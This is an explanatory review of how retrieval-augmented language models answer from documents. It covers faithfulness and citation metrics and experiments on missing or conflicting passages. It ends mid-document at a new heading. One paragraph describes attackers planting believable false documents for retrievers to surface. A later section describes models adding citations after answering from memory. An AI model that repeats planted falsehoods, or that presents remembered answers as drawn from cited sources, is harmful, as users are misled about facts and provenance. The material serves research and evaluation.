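# How reliably language models answer from retrieved documents: faithfulness, hallucination and self-reflective retrieval

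## How a language model answers from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A computer system searches a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, a database of court decisions or the open web, and passes what it finds to the model, which writes the answer. Search engines that print a written answer above their links work this way, as do chat assistants that look things up and legal research tools that reply in prose. Many of these systems cite their sources so that readers can check the answer. However, the method doesn't force the model to write only what the documents support, so researchers have to measure how often it does.

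### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages, often of about a hundred words, and a small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that very short passages leave some questions unanswerable and very long ones bring irrelevant text into the answer.

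A language model may first rewrite the user's question as a search query. This matters in conversation, where a request such as "explain this further" doesn't name the topic to search for. The retriever, or search component, computes an embedding for the query and selects the passages with the closest embeddings, perhaps a hundred of them. Some systems combine this with older keyword matching. A reranker, a second model that compares each passage with the question more closely, then reorders the passages, and the system keeps only the top few.

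The few retrieved passages go into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE. Its simplest prompt is typical and contains an instruction to write an accurate and concise answer, a handful of numbered passages with their titles, and the question. The model then generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time. Each choice depends on all the text so far and on the model's parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any document. Retrieval does not switch this memory off, so a single sentence of the answer can draw on both the passages and the memory, and readers cannot tell from the wording which part came from which.

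The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a text-generating model to an index of Wikipedia divided into 21 million passages. In one version of their design, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is approximately

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages *z*. The generator assigns the answer a probability with each passage in view, and the retriever's confidence in that passage sets its weight. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the query side of the retriever together. Many later systems skip the joint training and simply put all the chosen passages into one prompt for a general-purpose model.

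There were good reasons to expect a system that retrieves documents to make up less. A language model on its own cannot easily revise what it has learned or show where a statement came from, and it may make things up. People can inspect an index of documents, and its owner can update it without retraining anything. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare the change to moving from a closed-book to an open-book examination. A model working from memory may well give the right year for a famous court decision, but it may give a plausible wrong year for an obscure one. If the case record is in the prompt, the model only has to read off the date.

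Many systems now search more than once. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of "agentic" retrieval, describes a loop in which the model chooses when to search, what to search for and when to stop. It stores each result in a working memory that shapes the next step. Unlike the fixed sequence, this loop allows the model to search again if the first search goes badly. However, a false conclusion early in the loop can misdirect every later search.

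### Faithful and correct

A statement is faithful, or grounded, if the passages given to the model support it, and correct if it is true. An answer can be correct without being faithful. Lewis and colleagues considered it a strength that their model could sometimes give the right answer when no retrieved passage contained it, but the same behaviour is a problem for someone checking a legal or medical answer against its sources.

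Suppose a system has retrieved a page from a town library's website. According to the page, the library opened in 1931 and closes at 6 pm on Saturdays. The year is right, but the library now closes at 4 pm on Saturdays, and nobody has updated the page.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The library opened in 1931." The page gives this year, and it is right. | "The library closes at 6 pm on Saturdays." The page gives this time, but it is out of date. |
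| Unfaithful | "Ada Renn designed the building." She did, but the page has nothing about an architect. | "The library opened in 1913." The page gives 1931, which is the true year. |

For retrieval, a hallucination is best defined as any statement that the passages contradict or do not support. This definition covers the whole bottom row, including the true sentence about the architect. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) considered it too strict for their purposes. They called a true addition a "factual hallucination" and argued that a summary may include such additions if they improve it. A good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game.

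*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position for RAG and treats the retrieved text as the only authority. In its example, a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Plans differ and change, so what a model remembers about them is of little use, and the answer should come from the current documentation. The strict rule also lets a reviewer check every claim by reading only the passages. It does penalise harmless true statements that the passages don't support. But a reader who opens the library's page finds no more support for Ada Renn than for an architect the model invented, so the strict rule seems better for a system that offers its sources as proof.

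The claims in the bottom row also differ in how they relate to the page, which contradicts "1913" but gives no information about the architect. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state this distinction formally. If R is the reference text and c a claim, "R does not support c" is a weaker condition than "R supports the negation of c". They also point out that a program that compares claims only with the reference cannot tell whether an unsupported claim is true or false, because that requires evidence from elsewhere.

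Papers use these terms differently. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, instead use "faithfulness" to mean that the model actually relied on the source it cites. Magesh and colleagues count a legal answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misuses its source, which combines the two properties in a single label.

### Where an error can enter

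*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sixteen types of error in these systems. To examine whether an answer follows its documents, it is enough to consider five points where errors can enter.

1. The retriever misses the passage. Leung and colleagues give the case of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the reason referred to "the country" without naming it, and the retriever ranked it too low. A passage can also turn up in the first search and then fall below the reranker's cut-off, in which case the model never receives it.

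2. The retriever finds passages on the right subject, but they lack the answer. The proper response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is not enough. In another of their examples, a user asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered the company's year and did not mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing.

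3. The model misreads a passage that does contain the answer. It may attach one defendant's sentence to another or add up the wrong figures. Asked which of two firms had changed its board earlier, one system named the firm that it dated to December over the one that it dated to October of the same year.

4. The model sets the passage aside in favour of parametric memory. If the library's page allows twelve loans at a time and the model writes "ten" because older pages in its training data gave that number, the search succeeded and the answer is still wrong.

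5. The passage is itself false, or has become so. Magesh and colleagues describe a legal tool that answered a question about abortion law with a standard from an overruled decision. It cited a real case, still standing, that had described the older law.

A faithfulness check can catch errors at some of these points but not others. Comparing the answer with the passages reveals a misreading or a remembered number used in place of a printed one. It doesn't reveal that a passage is false, because an answer that repeats the passage is faithful. If a relevant passage is missed, the model may abstain, which is still faithful, or fill the gap from memory, which is unfaithful even if the answer is true. It may also give a partial answer that the passages fully support. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the documents out of their catalogue because these arise outside the system. That is sensible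 for an engineer looking for a component to repair, but the user still receives a wrong answer.

Designers can add checks to retrieval and generation. Self-RAG, for instance, trains the model to emit special words, called reflection tokens, that record a judgement about a retrieved passage or the model's own text.

### Claims, entailment and citations

To measure any of this, one has to decide what to count. A sentence is often too large a unit, because half of it may be supported and half not. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, a method for scoring long answers, therefore break the text into atomic facts, each a short statement with one piece of information. The more general term is atomic claim: the smallest part of an answer that can be checked on its own. The score of an answer is then

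supported claims ÷ all claims,

and the score of a system is the average over the answers it gives. Min and colleagues are open about what this takes for granted. Support has to be a clear yes or no, the sources must not conflict, and every claim weighs the same, so that a wrong dosage counts for no more than a wrong birthplace. The score also contains no reward for completeness. A system that writes two safe claims and stops will do very well on it.

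A checker looks for entailment between passage and claim, meaning that if the passage is true, the claim is true too. Researchers apply this less strictly than logicians and normally accept what an ordinary reader would take to follow. Entailment runs in one direction, so "the library is open from 10 am to 6 pm on Saturdays" entails "the library is open on Saturdays", but not the reverse. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for human annotators based on much the same idea. A simple form of the test is to put "according to this source" in front of the statement and see whether a reader would still agree. For large-scale checking, researchers use a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that determines whether a text supports a statement. Judge models also make mistakes, so an automatically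 measured rate always depends partly on the judge.

Two further measures assess citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined them for human annotators, and Gao and colleagues automated them in ALCE. One of them, citation recall, is the share of an answer's statements that their cited passages fully support. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.

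Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the sentence they are attached to. ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant if the cited passage does not entail the sentence by itself and the remaining cited passages still entail it. A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1. The recall requirement is needed because removing a passage does not show whether it helped when the full set of cited passages does not support the sentence.

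An invented example shows how the measures come apart. The system has retrieved three passages about the library:

- Passage A: The Tarn Street library opened in 1931. The children's room is on the first floor.
- Passage B: The library is open from 10 am to 6 pm on Saturdays.
- Passage C: Members may borrow twelve books at a time. Membership is free for residents.

The model writes four sentences, with its citations in parentheses:

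> The Tarn Street library opened in 1931 (A). It closes at 6 pm on Saturdays, and members can borrow twelve books at a time (A, B, C). Membership is free for residents, and visitors can join for a small fee (C). The children's room is on the first floor.

| Sentence | Claims supported by the passages | Citation recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year (A) | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
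| Saturday hours and loans (A, B, C) | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Membership (C) | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Children's room (no citation) | 1 of 1 | 0 | no citations |
| Whole answer | 5 of 6, or 83% | 2 of 4, or 50% | 3 of 5, or 60% |

The sentence on Saturday hours and loans needs both passages B and C to support it, so both score 1. Passage A adds nothing and scores 0. The sentence on membership fails because no passage mentions a fee for visitors. Its citation also fails, although passage C supports the first half of the sentence. Passage A supports the claim about the children's room, but the model attached no citation, so a faithful sentence lowers citation recall. The Saturday closing time is out of date, but it still counts as a supported claim, and the citation to passage B, which gives that time, scores 1.

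The automatic version is a little stricter than the human one. Under the rules of Liu and colleagues, annotators can give credit to a passage that supports part of a sentence, as long as the cited passages together support the whole sentence and no single passage does. ALCE's judge returns only yes or no, so such a passage scores 0 if the other cited passages support the whole sentence without it.

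Citation recall and citation precision don't measure whether an answer is useful. Gao and colleagues note that a system could copy out the top passage, cite it, and score almost perfectly on both without addressing the question. ALCE therefore scores correctness and fluency separately. Using both citation measures does help penalize indiscriminate citation, because a system that cited every page it found for every sentence would raise its recall but sharply lower its precision.

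### Why rates in different units do not compare

The library answer contains one invented claim, the fee for visitors. One of its six claims is therefore unfaithful (17%), as are one of its four sentences (25%) and the answer as a whole (100%). All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as "the hallucination rate".

The gap widens as answers grow longer. Suppose that 5% of a system's claims are unsupported and that each answer holds ten claims. If the claims go wrong independently of one another, an answer is free of unsupported claims with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The share of answers with at least one is therefore

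1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

A system with a claim-level rate of 5% can therefore have an answer-level rate of 40%. The answer-level rate would be 23% with five claims per answer and 64% with twenty.

Assuming that errors in claims are independent is convenient but probably inaccurate. A claim that builds on a false claim is likely to be false as well, and a failed search can cause errors throughout an answer. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) notes that standard metrics make the same assumption. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a thousand answers of ten claims each contain 500 unsupported claims. These affect 500 answers (50%) if each is in a different answer, but only 50 answers (5%) if they are grouped ten to an answer. The claim-level rate alone cannot show which case is closer to the truth, and users would find the two systems very different to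 work with.

Counting errors by claim or by answer can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one system writes three claims per answer, 8% of them unsupported, and another writes twenty, 3% of them unsupported. The first has the higher rate of unsupported claims, but, again assuming independence, only 22% of its answers contain one, against 46% for the second. This is why *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research agents, recommends reporting both rates, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) also reports both.

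Two published claim-level rates may still not match, because there is more than one way to split an answer into claims. "It closes at 6 pm on Saturdays" might count as one claim, or as two if the splitter treats opening on Saturdays as a separate fact. The library answer would then have seven claims, and its unsupported share would drop from 17% to 14% with no change to the text. *MedScore* (2025) compares several splitting methods on medical answers, and they produce different numbers of claims from the same responses.

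The error rate also depends on whether refusals are counted. If a system receives 100 questions, declines 40, and makes an unsupported claim in 12 of its 60 answers, its error rate is 20% of answers or 12% of questions. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of their average, as the 20% figure does. A study that included refusals and counted each as free of error would report 12%.

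## When passages lack the answer or contradict what the model learned

In ordinary use it is hard to tell why an answer departs from its sources, because the question, the search results and what the model learned all vary at once. Researchers therefore run controlled experiments in which they keep the question fixed, alter the passages in a known way and record how the answer changes. Some experiments remove the fact needed to answer the question, and others replace it with a false one. The best-known experiments used models released in 2024 or earlier, so their numbers are out of date, but a 2026 experiment repeated part of the same test on newer models.

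### Passages without the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a study from Google and two universities, defined when retrieved text holds enough to answer a question. A question Q with retrieved text C has sufficient context if and only if

there exists an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with a question about which laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains how mistyped addresses and moved pages cause the error is relevant but insufficient.

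An entailment test checks a particular answer against the passage, while a sufficiency test checks only whether the passage supplies some answer. A system can therefore test for sufficiency before it writes an answer and without knowing the correct one. A passage that gives a false answer still counts as sufficient, but passages that contradict each other do not, unless they also contain information that resolves the contradiction.

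Joren and colleagues labelled questions in bulk by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. Gemini agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test questions, compared with 83% for an entailment model that also received the reference answer. It judged the passages sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only about 45% in Musique and 44% in HotpotQA, where an answer often needs facts from several passages. A perfectly faithful model would have to decline more than half of the questions in those two sets.

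A judge model sorted the responses into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The study calls every wrong answer a hallucination, even if a passage supports it. On the 115 hand-labelled questions, 52 of which had insufficient passages, five models responded as follows.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Abstained, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
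| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Each question with insufficient passages accounts for almost two percentage points here, so small differences between models mean little. Differences within a row can be large, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely answered wrongly when the passages contained the answer, but did so more than a third of the time when they didn't.

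The remaining responses were correct even though the passages were insufficient. On the three larger test sets, the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some of these questions had a yes-or-no answer, which a model can guess. For others, the passages supplied one of the facts needed and the model had learned the rest in training. Although correct, these answers are at least partly unfaithful to the passages.

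Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o's rate changed little, from 34% to 31%. Correct answers replaced many of the refusals, which is an improvement, but Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text on the subject raises a model's confidence and leads it to guess.

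Insufficient passages can push a model's error rate above its rate with no passages, most plausibly when the model would otherwise have declined to answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma was wrong on 10.2% of questions with no passages and on 66.1% with insufficient ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those whose passages fell short, which may well be the harder ones. The error rate also does not rise in every model. Mistral 7B, a small open model that guessed freely without passages, went from 60% wrong to 44% on HotpotQA when it received them.

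*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) used edited passages for a more tightly controlled test. GPT-4o rewrote the passages for about 2,400 questions, removing the supporting evidence but keeping the rest coherent. In one case, the passage gives the proportions of different kinds of commuters in Dallas for 2015, and the question asks about 2009. The prompt told each model to use only the passages and to reply "unknown" if they lacked the information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied "unknown" to only 62% of the questions and GPT-4o to 60%. Phi-3-medium, a smaller model from Microsoft, did so for 7%, although it had answered 76% of the questions correctly from the original passages. Evidently, a model that is good at finding answers can still fail to notice when there is none. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best model still reached only 72%.

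A model could score perfectly on such a test by always replying "unknown". *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness by how a model answers the same question with two versions of the passages, which ideally differ only in the key fact. The model has to answer from one version and abstain on the other. Because the experimenters know the right answer, they can also identify cases where the model gives it without the evidence, which suggests that it relied on parametric memory.

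The 2024 percentages may not apply to current models, but the problem persists. *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search* (Rayyan, Abdelmonem et al., 2026) cites recent evaluations in which even modern reasoning models had difficulty deciding when not to answer.

### Deciding when to answer

The obvious remedy is to decline whenever the labeller finds the passages insufficient. Joren and colleagues reject this because it would throw away all the correct answers that models give in that situation. Their method instead combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

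p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ · confidence + b₂ · sufficient))).

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the three weights b are estimated from questions with known answers. The system answers if the estimated probability of error is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. A hospital might set a lower threshold than a trivia app and accept more refusals.

For open models, the confidence score comes from sampling 20 answers to each question and repeatedly prompting the model to judge whether the answer is right. This is too expensive with commercial models, so they instead output their two most likely answers with a probability for each. The sufficiency label comes from a model smaller than Gemini, which processes the passages in chunks and labels them sufficient if any one chunk is. It may therefore miss an answer whose parts are in different chunks.

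Compared with confidence alone, the combined score raised accuracy among the answered questions by over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered relatively few questions, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. It made no difference for Gemma on Musique, because the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. The gains are useful, but because the method aims for correctness, it lets a confident model answer from memory when the passages fall short. That may suit a general assistant, but a legal or medical tool that presents its passages as proof needs to refuse whenever they are insufficient, even though it will then refuse some questions it could have answered correctly.

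Training a model to abstain proved harder. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 where the passages were insufficient. After training, the model abstained on 2% of test questions, down from 12%, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. Training on the same examples with all the answers left in place had eliminated abstention, so the 400 replacements restored only a little of it. The experiment used one small model and an unstable training process, and larger efforts may do better.

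A system can also respond to insufficient passages by looking for better ones. Corrective RAG does this when a grader rates the passages poorly. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a commercial product that keeps searching until the context is sufficient. If a user asks for the specifications of the server used in a project, the first search may find a project document that gives only the server's identifier. A second search can then use the identifier to find the specifications. Retrieving more text in a single search works less well. Joren and colleagues found that lengthening the text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) barely increased how often it was sufficient, and Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) report in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that longer contexts bring in irrelevant material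 that makes answers worse.

Rayyan and colleagues put this kind of gate into a search tool for the website of an Egyptian bank. The tool answers only if the top result belongs to the right family of banking products and a confidence score is high enough. Otherwise it returns a message explaining why it has no answer. It abstained on all four test cases designed to require abstention, but four cases are too few to estimate how often it would fail in real use. In a larger retrieval test, the gate let through 214 of 220 queries, but nobody checked whether it was right to refuse the other six.

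### Passages that contradict memory

When the passages do contain an answer, it may differ from the one the model learned. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) created such conflicts deliberately in *ClashEval*. They took over 1,200 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that answers it. They asked six models every question without the document, to find out what each model remembered, and then with altered copies of the document. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10 and shifted years by up to a century. For names and places, GPT-4o wrote "slight", "significant" and "comical" variants, such as Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface for Bob Green.

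In the first two columns of results below, the model's remembered answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column shows the reverse.

| Model | Gave the document's false answer | Kept its own correct answer | Accepted a correct document over its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
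| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Only the two OpenAI models abandoned correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the study's summary gives that rate for models in general. Claude Opus did so half as often as GPT-4o and was just as likely to accept a correction, so a model can be better at rejecting wrong passages without becoming less likely to accept correct ones.

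The more implausible the alteration, the less often the models adopted it. GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of a certain drug was 20 mg, while the unaltered reference page gave 30 mg. When the page was changed to say 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. This tendency offers some protection against absurd errors but much less against a believable wrong number, which a human reader is also unlikely to notice.

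Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in the answer they gave without it. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the words of that answer. The relationship held in all six subject areas, with slopes ranging from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, the rate of following the document was 4.5 percentage points lower for each ten-point increase in confidence.

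Whether this helps depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. On drug doses, GPT-4o gave its remembered answers an average probability of 82% but got only 58% of them right, so it sometimes kept a wrong answer when it resisted the document. Wu and colleagues still tried using confidence to choose between the model's answers with and without the document, keeping whichever had the higher probability. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 69%, and to 75% when they ranked each probability among others from the same condition (with or without the document) and compared the ranks instead. The method roughly quadrupled errors from keeping a wrong remembered answer, though from a low level. It also requires access to word probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

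Models also followed the document less often when the prompt allowed them to use their own judgement than when it demanded strict adherence. In a separate run, adding four other documents on similar subjects cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the false answer from 58% to 38%. But the extra documents also made Claude Opus less likely to accept a correction, which it did 90% of the time from a single document and 78% of the time when four others accompanied it. Wu and colleagues warn that their collection contains far more errors than a normal one, so none of these rates estimate how often a deployed system goes wrong.

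FaithEval contains two further tests of conflict. In one, Ming and colleagues gave models 1,500 questions, each with two documents that supported different answers, and told them to reply "conflict" if the documents disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 94% of cases and GPT-4o in 93%, far above their scores for noticing a missing answer. Contradictions may be easier to notice because they appear in the text, whereas a model can establish that an answer is missing only by ruling out everything in the text. Llama 3.1 70B managed 56% and Gemma 2 27B only 25%. The instruction also lowered Claude's accuracy on normal passages from 90% to 85%.

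The other test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions in school science, each with a fabricated text arguing for a wrong option, such as that wood floats because it is magnetic. The prompt told the models to use only the text, and the false option counted as the right answer. GPT-4o chose it 47.5% of the time. Without any text, it had chosen the scientifically correct option 96.3% of the time. People who read the texts identified the intended option about 95% of the time, so the texts were clear enough. GPT-4o apparently answered from well-established knowledge despite the explicit instruction to use only the text.

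### The conflict test on models from 2026

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), an independent researcher's paper from May, tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The questions were divided into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the first condition, each question followed a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In the second, the model first answered without the false sentence, then received it as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of cases in which each model adopted the false answer.

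| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
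| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

ClashEval's main finding clearly still holds. Given a false sentence and no guidance, these models nearly always repeated it. In many cases they had no correct answer to begin with, since even GPT-5.5, the most accurate, answered only 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence. But lack of knowledge does not explain the result, because in a variant where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false one for 98% of the questions it had originally got right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 93%. These rates are higher than any in ClashEval, but they don't show that models have become more likely to adopt false answers, because ClashEval included absurd alterations, which lower the average.

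The link with confidence was still present, but weaker. For most of the models, how well known a fact was made little difference until they had already stated their own answer. After that, they gave up well-known facts much less readily than obscure ones. The largest change was in how well models followed instructions. When the prompt told them to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time, whereas GPT-4o had done so on fewer than half of FaithEval's science questions. Newer models may follow instructions better, or a wrong film director may be easier to accept than a claim that wood is magnetic. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

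Another limit is that a single assertive sentence is a poor imitation of a real web page. The paper also doesn't describe using extended reasoning, so a model that works through the evidence at length before answering might behave differently.

Fame may not be the best predictor of resistance either. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist correction by a passage more consistently on changeable facts, which vary over time or are open to dispute, than on popular ones. This is a problem for retrieval, because changing facts are the main reason to look things up. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's database entry. However, his questions concerned stable facts, and frequent edits to a film's entry are little indication that its director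 might change.

### What to do with a false passage

FaithEval marks a model as correct when it repeats a false passage, whereas ClashEval marks it as wrong. The repeated answer is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, like the answer that gave the Tarn Street library's old closing time.

There is a good case for following the passage by default. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly from memory. If 5% of the documents in a collection were false, and the two kinds of error were independent, only the document would be right for about 50% of the questions (0.95 × 0.53) and only memory for about 2% (0.05 × 0.47). When the two disagree and one of them is right, it is therefore more than twenty times as likely to be the document. This ratio falls if the documents are less reliable or the model's memory is more accurate on the subject.

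However, someone who asks for a safe dose wants the true one, even if the retrieved passage contains a misprint. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that reviews earlier tests, points out that developers train models mainly to be accurate about the world. FaithEval's science questions require models to set that training aside. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that no fixed rule works, because enforcing adherence to the passage and trusting only the model's memory can each do harm, depending on the task. It also finds that a judge model's own knowledge can bias its verdicts. A judge may therefore mark a faithful answer as an error because the passage contradicts what the judge learned.

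Part of the disagreement goes away once the instruction is clear. If the user asks what a document contains, the faithful answer is the right one, even if the document is false. If the user asks about the world, a model with strong reasons to doubt a passage can report the passage's claim and add that it conflicts with other knowledge. This seems better than silently choosing either side, because the user learns about the conflict and can check. Neither benchmark is designed to reward this response when a single document is false. FaithEval gives credit for reporting a conflict only when two documents disagree. *Thomson* (2026), which uses FaithEval to assess models for legal work, keeps the unanswerable and inconsistent parts and leaves out the false science. This selection is sensible for legal work because gaps and contradictions are both common in case files.

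Some false passages are planted deliberately. Anyone who can publish a web page or add to a shared collection can put a false document where a retriever may find it, and an attacker will make it look relevant and believable. Models adopt believable falsehoods most readily, so error rates for accidental mistakes probably understate this risk. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of such attacks, suggests that stronger recent models may resist a bare false assertion better because they compare it with what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata's results give little support for this, at least when the prompt contains no warning. Adding a warning that the sources may be unreliable helps some models considerably, but he did not test it against a determined attacker. Faithfulness checks do not catch false passages, so it is safer to control who can add documents and to compare independent sources.

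### Unsupported answers after a good search

All of these experiments manipulate the passages. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) left the search results unchanged and varied whether the model could use the passages, its memory, or both. They split 4,500 questions from HotpotQA and a medical collection into about 35,000 smaller questions, or facets, and retrieved five passages for each. Three models then answered every facet in three modes. In strict mode, they could use only the passages and had to return "no answer" if the passages didn't support one. In soft mode, they could combine the passages with memory, and in the third mode they received no passages.

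The comparison is meant to show where errors arise. If the model fails without passages but succeeds in strict mode, retrieval has helped. This happened for 38% of the facets in each collection. If the retriever finds closely related passages but the model fails in strict mode and succeeds in soft mode or from memory alone, the evidence is classed as "overridden". This happened for 28% of the medical facets and 42% of those from HotpotQA. Retrieval failed outright for 7% and 6%, respectively. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models fail to use good evidence far more often than retrievers fail to find it.

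The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The study infers an override from the similarity between passage and question, but a similar passage may not contain the answer, as the two passages about error 404 show. In the study's own worked example, one facet is which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American college football game. The best passage has a high similarity score of 0.82, but the entailment checker found no support for the answer in any passage. Strict mode returned "no answer", which looks like a proper abstention, and soft mode supplied the player's name from memory. The study counts this as overridden evidence, although the passages may not have contained the answer. An unknown share of the 28% and 42% must be cases like this.

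The results still support the narrower finding that closely matching passages do not guarantee a faithful answer. Letting models use memory also improved the scores. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.47 in strict mode, 0.58 in soft mode and 0.52 with no passages, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the reference answer. A refusal scores zero on that scale, so abstentions lowered the strict-mode score even when they were justified. A developer who tuned a system on this score alone would favor the setting that allows unsupported statements. All three models are also small or old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

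When a question takes several steps to answer, an unsupported claim in the middle of the reasoning may not be visible in the final answer. The *GRACE* (2026) benchmark labels each step of a model's written reasoning as faithful only if every new claim in it is supported by the passages or follows logically from them. Under that rule, a model that filled in the Sugar Bowl player from memory would fail at that step, even if its final answer named the right man.

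## Whether the cited passage produced the answer

A passage can support a statement that the model produced without using it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. It may write "Berlin" from parametric memory, look for a retrieved passage that agrees, and cite that. They call this post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same sentence and citation as if the model had taken the answer from the passage. Citation recall and citation precision cannot distinguish the two cases either, because they only compare the passage with the statement. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the passage also influenced the statement.

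A citation suggests that the system works from its documents, but a model may answer from memory and add citations afterwards. This hardly matters to a reader who opens the cited page and finds the statement there. But such a model may keep giving the old answer after someone corrects the document. It may also cite a poor match, such as a passage on Berlin's nightlife that never says the city is a capital. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where documents are hard to check and trust in a wrong answer can do serious harm.

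### Planting words in another passage

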